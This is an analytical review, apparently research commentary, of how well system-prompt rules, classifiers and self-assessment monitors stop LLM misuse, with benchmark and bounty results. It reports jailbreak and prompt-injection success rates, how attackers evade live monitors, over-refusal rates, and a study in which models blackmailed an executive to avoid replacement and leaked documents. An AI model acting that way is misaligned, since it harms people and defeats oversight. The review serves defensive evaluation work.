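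The training does seem to carry over. GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of following higher-priority rules rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, the model's rate of unsafe behaviour on a set of difficult conversations fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and it did not become less helpful. Its score on conflicts between the system prompt and the developer's separate instructions stayed at 86%. The trained model was also slightly worse as an ordinary assistant, beating OpenAI's older o1 model in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

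OpenAI then paid 127 people to attack both versions, usually offering a $510 bounty for each combination of model and type of task. They got the trained model to break the rule on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2% for the other version, even though they made more attempts per task on the trained model (an average of 52, compared with 33). Only about 0.4% of individual attempts on the trained model succeeded, but people could attempt each task repeatedly, so they succeeded on a much larger share of tasks.

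Other papers vary the training method. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason, before answering, about how the user's request relates to the system prompt. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and accounts for the severity of a violation. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), both the preferred and the rejected answer come from running code, so no model has to write or grade them.

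### How well current models keep their rules

*IH-Benchmark* (2026), by McCauley, Kan and Martin of the security company HiddenLayer, compared 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios that contain a conflict. In some scenarios, a user asks for something the system prompt forbids. In the others, text that a tool returns, such as an email or a web page, contains an instruction that interferes with the user's task. On average, the models followed the higher-priority instruction 84.6% of the time when it conflicted with a user's request and 69.6% of the time when it conflicted with tool text. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8% across configurations. In similar scenarios without a conflict, the averages were 96.6% and 98.3%, so the tasks themselves were not the main difficulty.

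A model could do well against users but much worse against documents. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% against users and 61.2% against documents, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% and 100.0%.

Models also followed some types of rule more reliably than others. They stayed within permitted topics 97.1% of the time, which is encouraging for an AI receptionist that should talk only about appointments. They obeyed a ban on one tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on calling any tool only 53.2%. Operators can enforce a total ban with ordinary software instead.

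McCauley and colleagues also varied the wording of the system prompt. They first stated each rule plainly, then added clauses to strengthen it, such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. In a third version, they also specified the exact refusal the model should give.

| Model | Plain rule | With strengthening clauses | With a prescribed refusal as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium) | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
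| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Average of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

Better wording alone, amounting to a few sentences, cut the average failure rate from 21.7% to 6.8%. The scores in the last column are harder to interpret because a model had to both keep the original rule and give the prescribed refusal. DeepSeek's score may have dropped only because it refused in its own words.

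Warnings about untrusted tool text gave more uneven results. A detailed warning raised the average from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20 went from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5% with every prompt. An operator who changes the main model therefore has to test the system prompt again. All of these scenarios had a single user message written from a fixed template, so they don't cover long conversations or attackers who learn from each failure.

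### Long conversations and the claude.ai system prompt

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 includes tests in which a second Claude model plays a user who steers the conversation towards harm over several turns. A conversation passes only if the model under test behaves appropriately throughout. Anthropic ran these tests without a system prompt and again with the prompt from claude.ai, its consumer chat service.

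| Model | Child safety, no system prompt | Child safety, claude.ai prompt | Suicide and self-harm, no system prompt | Suicide and self-harm, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 96% | 58% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% | 96% | 61% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 85% | 74% | 82% |

The system card's summary reports some regressions on suicide and self-harm and room for improvement on child safety. It says that updates to the claude.ai system prompt "largely dealt with" both. The Fable 5 scores are consistent with that claim, but they compare the whole prompt with no prompt, so they don't measure how much of the gain came from the updates.

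Fable 5 also runs with classifiers, but these probably explain little of the gain. The new classifiers cover subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards, scored 89% and 54% with no system prompt, close to Fable 5's scores under the same condition.

Anthropic's reviewers found that the prompt reduced two unwanted habits in conversations about self-harm, only partly corrected a third, and had less effect on a fourth, validating self-harm as a way of coping. Sonnet 4.6 scored lower on child safety with the prompt (85% ± 4) than without it (92% ± 3). The margins of error just touch, so the difference could be chance, but it is a reason to measure a prompt's effect on each model.

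Vendors such as ElevenLabs argue for separate checks partly because agents drift from their instructions in long conversations. At first sight, Fable 5's results support this. Without a system prompt, it responded safely to 99.3% of single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, but behaved appropriately throughout only 58% of conversations. Part of the gap is arithmetic, though. If hₖ is the chance that the model first goes wrong at reply k, given that it has not done so before, then

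share of conversations without a violation = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

Drift means that hₖ, the failure rate at reply k, rises as the conversation goes on. But a constant failure rate of 2.7% per reply would also give a 58% pass rate over a hypothetical 20 replies. The simulated user was also trying to steer the model towards harm, which a single message can't do to the same extent. Distinguishing drift from these other causes requires the failure rate for each reply, which a pass rate for whole conversations doesn't provide.

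The total matters more than the cause to an operator whose rule must hold for the whole call. Hierarchy training also seems to help here. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5-Mini on conversations collected from people attacking earlier OpenAI models, and found that its score on conflicts between system prompt and user rose from 84% to 95% after this training.

### Explicit prohibitions in a blackmail scenario

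Unlike most of these tests, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study, from June 2025, had no attacker pushing the model to break its rule. Anthropic gave models control of an email account at an invented company. A model could learn from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Nobody asked for anything harmful, but models from several developers threatened to expose the affair. In a second scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor.

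Anthropic then added explicit prohibitions to the system prompt, including one against using people's private affairs to influence decisions. Harmful actions became less frequent, but some models still carried them out, even though no one had jailbroken them and a rule explicitly prohibited what they did.

However, Anthropic contrived the scenario so that a harmful act was the obvious way for the model to avoid replacement. Few real email accounts contain both a threat to the model and material it could use for blackmail. A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. The rates in this experiment are therefore weak evidence of how often a working email agent would blackmail anyone, or of how much a prohibition would help in ordinary office work. The experiment does show that a clear prohibition can fail even when nobody is attacking the model.

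*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) includes a small repetition of both scenarios, using the same type of system prompt and tools as the original. None of its 48 runs ended in a harmful action. If the true rate of harmful actions is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Even if the runs were independent, the result would therefore be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Some of the blackmail runs also hit a length limit before the model had finished deciding, and the researchers counted these as harmless. The experiment compared two ways of prompting a model to reason and did not test the effect of a prohibition. Because no condition produced any harmful actions, it also could not have shown a reduction in them.

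### What an instruction can do that a filter cannot

An operator can change an instruction in minutes, without collecting examples or training anything. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model gave people who used illegal drugs too much specific guidance, such as doses and combinations, when they framed the request as harm reduction. Anthropic rewrote the default system prompt to forbid such guidance while still allowing information that could save a life in the moment. According to Anthropic, the change significantly improved the model's behaviour in single-message tests on claude.ai. Training the model to make the same distinction remains a task for future releases.

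The drug rule also requires the model to give a different answer. A yes-or-no filter could block a reply that contained a dose, but the main model would still have to write the emergency advice that belonged in its place, even if the filter triggered a retry.

In *Beyond Static Alignment*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose between answering, refusing and guiding the user towards something constructive. Some of its rules are fixed in training, and the operator can set others in the prompt. OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b was slightly safer across five benchmarks (97.6% safe replies, compared with 95.9%), but it scored only 0.03 to 0.04 out of 1 for helpfulness on two of them because it refused outright. On a measure that combines safety and helpfulness, the small model scored 0.201 and gpt-oss-120b 0.154. Language models judged helpfulness, and one of them was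 gpt-oss-120b.

Si and colleagues call prompt-based guardrails "prompt-fragile", so they train the most critical rules into the model and leave only the adjustable ones to the prompt.

A main model can also use the whole conversation when it applies a rule. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user spread a request for help with a covert influence campaign over several messages. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the user had already assembled through the earlier ones. An output classifier that saw only one reply at a time might have found nothing wrong with any of the replies.

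Safety instructions, like classifiers, can block harmless requests. With the claude.ai prompt, Fable 5's share of unsafe replies to single harmful requests fell from 3.1% to 1.5%, but its refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects rose from 0.01% to 0.49%. That is still only about one in 200, and unlike a termination, a refusal lets the user rephrase. Developers who build their own products on Fable 5 do not automatically get the claude.ai prompt, so Anthropic urges them to add comparable safeguards.

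### What a low violation rate leaves open

A test result is an average over the situations in the test. Let z stand for a type of situation, π(z) for its share of the test and v(z) for the rate at which the model breaks the rule in it. The measured violation rate is

R = the sum of π(z) × v(z) over all types z

No term in the sum can be larger than R, so the most that R guarantees about any one type of situation is

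v(z) ≤ R / π(z)

Suppose a clinic measures a violation rate of 0.7% across its test calls, and 1% of those calls involve a distressed parent asking about a child's medicine. The model could have given forbidden advice in up to 70% of such calls. If the test included no such calls, the result would put no limit on the violation rate for them. Tests of classifiers have the same limitation, but a classifier and an instruction that both score well may fail on different kinds of calls.

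Even a perfect score doesn't rule out failures. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100.0% when tool text contradicted the user's task, in a part of the benchmark with 1,824 conflict scenarios. By the same 3/n calculation, no failures in 1,824 independent scenarios would still allow a true failure rate of up to about 0.16%. The real uncertainty is greater because McCauley and colleagues built the scenarios from only 28 families of rules, so many are closely alike.

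Attackers widen the gap between test and use because they look for situations where v(z) is high and return to them. Guo and colleagues saw this with a GPT-5-Mini they had trained, which scored 100% on OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections. When they trained another model to attack it on the rule-keeping tasks, the attacks rarely worked at first but succeeded more often as the attacker's training went on, although the defending model had not changed.

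## Experiments that compare instructions with separate checks

A fair comparison of an instruction with a separate check has to use the same main models and tasks for both. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with office agents. One condition added safety instructions to the system prompt, and another used a second model to inspect tool calls before they ran. The checks did better with all six main models, although the two conditions differed in more than which model applied the rule.

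### Safety instructions and tool-call checks in office work

The benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, has 580 scenarios covering customer service, email, calendars, finance, business intelligence and internal company knowledge. Each scenario consists of a user's request, tools that return simulated results, and the correct sequence of tool calls. In one, a customer asks for all his orders from the past 30 days. The agent has to look up the customer's identity and today's date, list the orders for that period, and report the status of each.

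In 182 scenarios, Naik and colleagues altered a tool's result to make the task harder. In the altered version of the orders example, the tool returns only three of the five orders, but its summary still gives a total of five. The agent should report the three orders and mention the discrepancy rather than invent the other two. Other alterations include error messages, very long results and prompt injections.

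An agent passed a scenario only if both its tool calls and its final reply were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the results and agreed with human annotators on 56 of 60 sampled cases. Without any added safeguard, even the best combination of model and software framework had an average pass rate of only 74.8%. For most models, the most common failure was leaving out a tool call the task needed, such as checking for conflicts before creating a calendar event.

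Naik and colleagues then built three checks, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first tested whether a proposed call contained the information the tool required, such as a customer's ID. The second was for necessary calls that the agent had skipped, and the third was for calls that were redundant or irrelevant. Each check received the conversation so far, the available tools and the proposed call.

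If every check passed, the tool ran. If any check failed, software combined the objections into one message and returned it to the agent, which revised its plan and tried again. After two failed retries, the software blocked the call permanently and sent a person an alert with the full history attached. At the clinic, an agent that tried to book an appointment without looking at the doctor's diary would first receive a message pointing this out. A member of staff would have to step in only if the agent kept trying.

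The gains below are in percentage points over the same model with neither safeguard.

| Main model | Safety instructions | Checks on tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.4 | +5.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.3 | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +5.5 | +7.7 |

The checks also beat the instructions with the other two models, Qwen3-Max and GPT-OSS-120B, and the gains fell within the same range of 2.8 to 7.7 points.

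Naik and colleagues also counted how many individual scenarios changed result for Claude Opus 4.5 on LlamaIndex, one of the three frameworks. With the checks, the agent passed 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed without them (19.9%) and failed 2 of the 429 it had passed (0.5%). Chance is an unlikely explanation, because random variation between runs should have made about as many results worse as better.

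The 0.5% is the rate of spoiled tasks, however, not of mistaken interventions. If a check objected to a correct call and the agent got the call through on its next attempt, the task still counted as a pass, so the checks could have raised many more than two false alarms. Two spoiled tasks out of 429 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%.

### Why the checks may have had an advantage

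A change of 0.3 or 0.4 points amounts to about two scenarios out of 580, so the instructions made essentially no difference to three of the strongest models. Naik and colleagues suggest that capable models have already learned the relevant habits. The instructions may also have addressed the wrong problem. Naik and colleagues modelled them on an earlier benchmark of agent safety, but designed the checks after seeing which mistakes their own agents made most often. General safety advice probably won't help an agent notice that it hasn't checked a calendar. Better wording helped much more in McCauley and colleagues' tests, where the extra sentences reinforced the exact rule under test.

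Designing the checks this way is sensible engineering, but it makes the result weak evidence of how well they would catch new failures. A fairer test would have used one set of scenarios to design the checks and another to measure them, or put the three checks' questions in the system prompt as well.

Unlike the instructions, the checks also gave the agent a specific correction and up to two more attempts. In most cases, the task could succeed only if the agent followed the correction, so much of the gain probably depended on the main model's compliance. Only the permanent block takes effect whatever the main model does. The experiment is therefore better evidence that feedback helps an agent than that a separate check works when the agent disobeys. Blocks may also be more useful than the scores indicate, because a task that ended with a blocked call and an alert to a person would probably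 count as a failure, even if the block had prevented a serious mistake.

About 80% of Claude Opus 4.5's failures remained, and the design of the checks may explain some of them. The checks run only when the agent proposes a tool call, so they miss cases where it forgets the last call it needs and writes its answer instead. None of the three checks reads the final reply, so they would not catch an agent that invented two missing orders or stop a receptionist agent from telling a patient how much ibuprofen to take.

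Most of the failures in the benchmark are also very different from that example. An agent fails if it gets a date format wrong or keeps repeating an unhelpful call. These mistakes matter to a business, but the agent is usually trying to do what its operator wants. An agent that a caller has talked into breaking a rule may react quite differently to a correction.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios and their correct answers, ran the checks and judged the results. Two human annotators had to approve every scenario, which should have removed the worst errors. But if the checker and the judge treat the same sequence of calls as correct, the checker has an advantage it would not have in a real office.

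Seven of the eight researchers work for Vectara, which sells one of the three frameworks in the benchmark. They do not appear to have favoured it. Vectara's framework came first with three models and last with the other three, and the researchers built the checks in LlamaIndex. The conflict of interest matters more for the comparison of safeguards, because a company that sells an agent platform benefits if businesses believe that a good system prompt is not enough.

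### A prompt reminder and Llama Guard under the same attacks

In conversations with users who are trying to cause harm, the prompt did better than the separate classifier in one respect. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, against seven automated attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. The defences included the self-reminder from Xie and colleagues and Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta, both adapted for long conversations. The paper also measured how often the model fully answered harmless requests, using two sets of prompts on sensitive subjects.

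| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Reminder in the prompt | 44.0% | 61.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

With six of the seven methods, the reminder stopped more attacks than Llama Guard did. But it also reduced the number of harmless requests the model answered in full by just over a third. The reminder lowered successful attacks by 31 points and full answers by 32, while Llama Guard lowered them by 20 and 3 points respectively.

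On these figures, a business with few attackers and many honest customers would probably prefer Llama Guard. However, ordinary customers would suffer less from the reminder than the table suggests, because the harmless prompts were deliberately borderline. Operators can also make a classifier stricter by lowering its threshold. To show which method was better, the experiment would have had to compare them at the same rate of refusals on harmless requests.

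The ranking also depends on the attack and the main model. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacks on the older Vicuna-7B, a guard model worked far better than a safety prompt. Llama Guard did much worse against the attacks spread over several messages. With two of the seven methods, it did not measurably increase the effort an attacker needed per success. Miah and colleagues argue that defences designed to judge single messages adapt badly to attacks in which each message looks innocent.

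Their own method, TRACE, trains the main model to write an assessment before every reply. In it, the model lists signs of manipulation, makes the best case for an innocent reading and for a hostile one, scores the conversation's risk from 1 to 5, and then decides whether to answer, answer cautiously or decline. In tests of multi-turn attacks, the share of turns with at least one warning sign rose from 4% at the first turn to 85% by the seventh.

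TRACE had an advantage over the reminder and Llama Guard because its training included examples of five of the seven attacks. The two attacks missing from its training succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time, compared with 80.8% and 48.3% against the undefended model. This is good evidence that a main model can be trained to judge a conversation before it replies, but weaker evidence about operators' instructions, because most businesses cannot retrain the model they use.

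### Giving both layers the same rule

In both experiments, the separate checker applied different rules from those in the main model's prompt. The reminder was to behave responsibly, while Llama Guard applied its own categories of harm. Naik and colleagues used general safety instructions in the prompt and specific questions about tool calls in the checks. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of moving a rule out of the prompt from the effect of changing the rule.

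A cleaner experiment would need four conditions. For the clinic, the rule could be "do not recommend a dose", and researchers would count how often a dose reached a simulated patient. With invented rates, the results might look like this:

| | No checker | With checker |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 40% | 4% |
| With instruction | 5% | 2% |

Without the instruction, this checker lets through 4 of every 40 violations, or 10%. With the instruction, it lets through 2 of every 5, or 40%, because the violations that remain after a good instruction are harder to catch. An operator who saw only the top row would expect the two layers together to let through 0.5%, a quarter of the actual rate. Researchers could find this error by running all four conditions, provided that a block ended the call and did not trigger a retry. They would also have to run harmless calls in every condition to measure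 how often the safeguards interfere with them.

### Claude as its own checker

Anthropic has a system that falls between the two methods, because the main model also does the checking. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after each of Claude's replies, software appends a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. According to Business Today, users do not see these assessments, which have run since June 2026 on a large share of Claude's traffic.

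The model that applies the rule has read everything the user wrote, as with a safety instruction. Like a separate check, though, it judges the reply after it is written and has only one question to answer. A model that gave in to a persistent user may still recognise afterwards that it should not have. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, doubts that this is reliable. He points out that a small separate model understands less of the context but has not already been persuaded by the text that misled the main model. In the terms of the earlier theory, he expects errors in the reply and the assessment to be correlated.

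凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes how Claude was trained to make these assessments in two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read Anthropic's full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. This stage trained Claude only on the assessments, not on the conversations before them, so that it would not learn to produce the harmful material it was judging. In the second stage, Claude received a score for getting the format, verdict, type and subtype of harm, and refusal status right, and for matching the stronger model's judgment of how urgent the case was.

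### What the detection rates measure

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. They measure these rates against a stronger classifier, which is another model working from a written prompt. The 78% is therefore the share of conversations flagged by that classifier that Claude also flags, and harmful conversations that both miss are not counted.

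Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier finds 900 of them. Claude would flag 702 of those 900, plus anywhere from none to all of the other 100, so it would detect between 70% and 80% of the total. The measured false-positive rate can be too high, because a test of this kind counts it as a mistake when Claude correctly flags a conversation that the stronger classifier missed.

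The 78% also covers both the potentially harmful requests that Claude refused and those it complied with. The second group matters more to an operator, and Claude's detection rate there could be much lower. As an invented example, if Claude had refused in 90% of the harmful conversations and flagged 85% of those, an overall rate of 78% would mean it had flagged only 15% of the conversations in which it complied. A high overall rate therefore does not settle O'Shei's objection.

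If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than one in ten of Claude's flags would be correct, and ending every flagged conversation would cut off about 1% of harmless ones.

### Why Anthropic does not use it to block

Business Today reports that the system only flags conversations for later investigation, while Anthropic relies on its existing real-time safeguards to stop harmful requests. One reason is that self-assessment works poorly when used to block requests in real time, where, according to 凤凰网, it would reduce attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. These figures are for attempts by people or programs to defeat the safeguard, so they are not comparable with the 78% and 94% for detecting harmful conversations in general.

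The article's explanation is that attackers can see which message triggered a live block, so they can keep changing their wording until something works. Repeated attempts would help them even without that feedback. If the assessment missed 22% of attempts at random, an attacker with three tries would get at least one past it 53% of the time. Shared context could also be responsible, since an attack that works on the reply may also work on the assessment. Attackers can learn from any live block, including one by a separate classifier, but the shared context is a particular weakness of a model that checks itself.

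Checks that run in the background give attackers no feedback and don't interrupt honest users. 凤凰网 reports that every night Anthropic groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to its safety team. Requiring several flags makes false positives much less of a problem. If an honest user had 20 conversations in a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more flags would be about one in 1,000. But a nurse who asked about overdoses all day might still get several false flags.

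Asking Claude itself also takes less computation. A separate model has to process the whole conversation again, whereas Claude still has its intermediate results in memory and needs to process only the short instruction and its own answer. *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, puts the answer at about 10 tokens and the extra computation at under 2%, compared with about 24% for an earlier Anthropic safeguard. TRACE, which reasons before it replies, averaged 251 extra tokens per turn even in harmless conversations.

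Self-assessment depends heavily on how capable the main model is. 凤凰网 describes a test of four model sizes in which the smallest detected about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. Hossain and colleagues' results suggested that a small model can be a useful checker because its errors differ from those of a frontier model. That benefit disappears if the small model misses most violations, and in this system a small main model would have only itself as a checker.

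Anthropic also tested whether Claude could recognise harm that its assessment training had left out. When the researchers removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from that training, detection of the missing category hardly fell. 凤凰网 reports a detection rate of 80% to more than 90% for fraud, and Prothom Alo reports 90% for the omitted threats. The result is encouraging, but Claude had presumably read a great deal about fraud and hacking in its general training. The test shows that Claude can apply existing knowledge to a new task, which is easier than recognising a kind of harm nobody has described.

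In practice, self-assessment has found serious misuse that other tools missed. Prothom Alo reports that in August alone it identified more than 100,000 incidents involving child sexual abuse material linked to a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the authorities. In September, according to 凤凰网, it led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude to write software for large-scale romance and investment scams. For misuse on that scale, finding an account after the fact can prevent much further harm. The same arrangement would protect a clinic much less, because the patient would already have heard the dose by the time anyone reviewed the flag.

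## Attack trials of output classifiers: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's real-time safeguards include the Constitutional Classifiers, trained models that can cut off a reply while the main model is still writing it. They screen for content that would help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hundreds of people have tried to defeat them, many for prize money, and these attempts provide unusually direct evidence of how a separate check holds up when attackers can learn from each failure.

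Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed the first version of the classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, to stop universal jailbreaks, which are attack strategies that get detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a subject. A novice trying to make a weapon would need a method that works reliably at every step, because the process has many steps and he can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

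### From a written list to a trained classifier

The developers start with two lists in plain English, which they call a constitution. In the version for chemical weapons, one list covers forbidden subjects, such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and the other covers permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. The permitted list also includes creating a fake ID and running a phishing scam, because this classifier was meant to detect only chemical weapons and other safeguards had to deal with the rest. "Listing common medications and their uses" is permitted too, so the classifier would probably let the clinic's agent name a dose of ibuprofen.

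A language model without safety training then writes requests and replies for every category, so the developers don't have to find real conversations about subjects such as nerve agents. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and the developers add ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors. To change the rule, they edit the list of categories, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

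The permitted list helps the classifier catch attacks as well as avoid false blocks. Including examples from it improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because they showed the classifier where the boundary lay between permitted and prohibited content. Sharma and colleagues also compared their trained classifiers, which used Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following a written prompt. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run.

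### Stopping a reply midway

The 2025 system had an input classifier that read the request and an output classifier that read only the reply. After each new token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the reply.

Each training example has a single label y for the whole reply, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. If pₖ is the classifier's score after k tokens, training minimises

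loss = λ·L + the sum over k of −[y·log pₖ + (1 − y)·log(1 − pₖ)]

The sum penalises scores that are far from the label. L measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text, and the constant λ sets its weight.

During use, one high score is enough to stop a reply, so the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. Training on the highest score alone can be unstable, because only one token affects each update. Sharma and colleagues therefore started training with the individual scores and gradually replaced each pₖ with the maximum of p₁ to pₖ.

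An output classifier can still stop a reply too late. In a test with 10,000 synthetic attacks, it stopped 117 replies after harmful text had already appeared on the screen. That is a good result for weapons, where an attacker needs long and detailed instructions. It would be less reassuring for a clinic, because the forbidden part of a reply may be only two words long.

### The prototype that nobody fully broke

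For the first trial, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 were active, which Sharma and colleagues defined as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked at least three times. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many their jailbreak worked on. An automated grader counted an answer as a success if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

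The researchers estimated from usage logs that the trial involved 4,720 hours of effort, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of that range. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard. When the grader required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five. The most successful participant answered six at that standard across all his reports.

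One report appeared to succeed. The output classifier had correctly flagged the reply, but a fault in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted as success, because an attack that answers some of the questions also reveals a gap. Sharma and colleagues give a simple model that supports their choice. They assume that an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with full detail and 50% of the time with half the detail. Someone who did as well as their best participant would get full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest, so his chance per step would be

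0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, safeguards reduce an attacker's chance of finishing from about 8% to about 0.0002%. Over five steps, they reduce it only from 77% to 27%, so Willison's objection is stronger for shorter tasks. In the model, an attacker can also never recover from a mistake, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

A bigger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Even a mediocre classifier will stop many attacks if its threshold is low enough to block almost half of ordinary traffic. The trial was therefore weak evidence that a usable version would resist attacks.

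In a random sample of the participants' prompts, the classifiers reduced successful attacks far more than the main model's safety training did. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against the normal model. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without classifiers because many participants had changed the questions to get past the safeguards. These results came from the prototype, which had a very high refusal rate.

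### A usable version and the public trial

The revised system covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it with synthetic jailbreaks, including types missing from the training data. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The researchers had chosen the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, so 4.4% may be slightly too low.

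In a sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. The increase was small enough to be due to chance. Running the classifiers increased computation by an estimated 23.7%.

The classifiers block chemistry questions much more often than the average. Among real users' chemistry questions, they blocked a further 3.4% beyond those the main model refused. They wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Widening the rule also increases wrongful refusals. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader list of subjects, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

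In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded against chemical-weapons questions. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight such questions. No one succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

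The prototype trial produced no universal jailbreak in roughly 4,700 hours, and the trial of the new version produced one in 3,700. These results are too close to show that the new version was weaker.

Anthropic points out that the public trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and update the system.

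### Judging a reply together with the request

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes further tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Both had much more access than the public, including to unprotected models, internal documents and the classifiers' live scores. They found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to redesign the system instead of just patching that flaw.

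*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to this system. It explains that the old output classifier could pass a harmful reply that looked innocent without the request, and that the input classifier could pass a request whose purpose became clear only from the reply. The clinic has a milder version of this problem when its agent answers "Yes, that should be fine" to a question about doubling a dose.

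The new design uses an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then checks the reply against it as the reply is generated. The classifier therefore also reads whatever an attacker wrote. Government testers had used prompt injections to get past some of Anthropic's early classifiers, a flaw Anthropic says it has fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

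| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Extra computation (older pair = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Per query, testers found less than half as many vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier as in the older pair. But they found only 15 in total, so the difference could be due to chance. If the two systems were equally strong, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time.

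The evidence is stronger if we combine the three systems that read the whole exchange. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about one time in 20. This estimate assumes that the queries were independent and the trials identical, but Anthropic changed the prizes and half of the questions before the last two trials. The ranking of the three newer systems could easily be due to chance.

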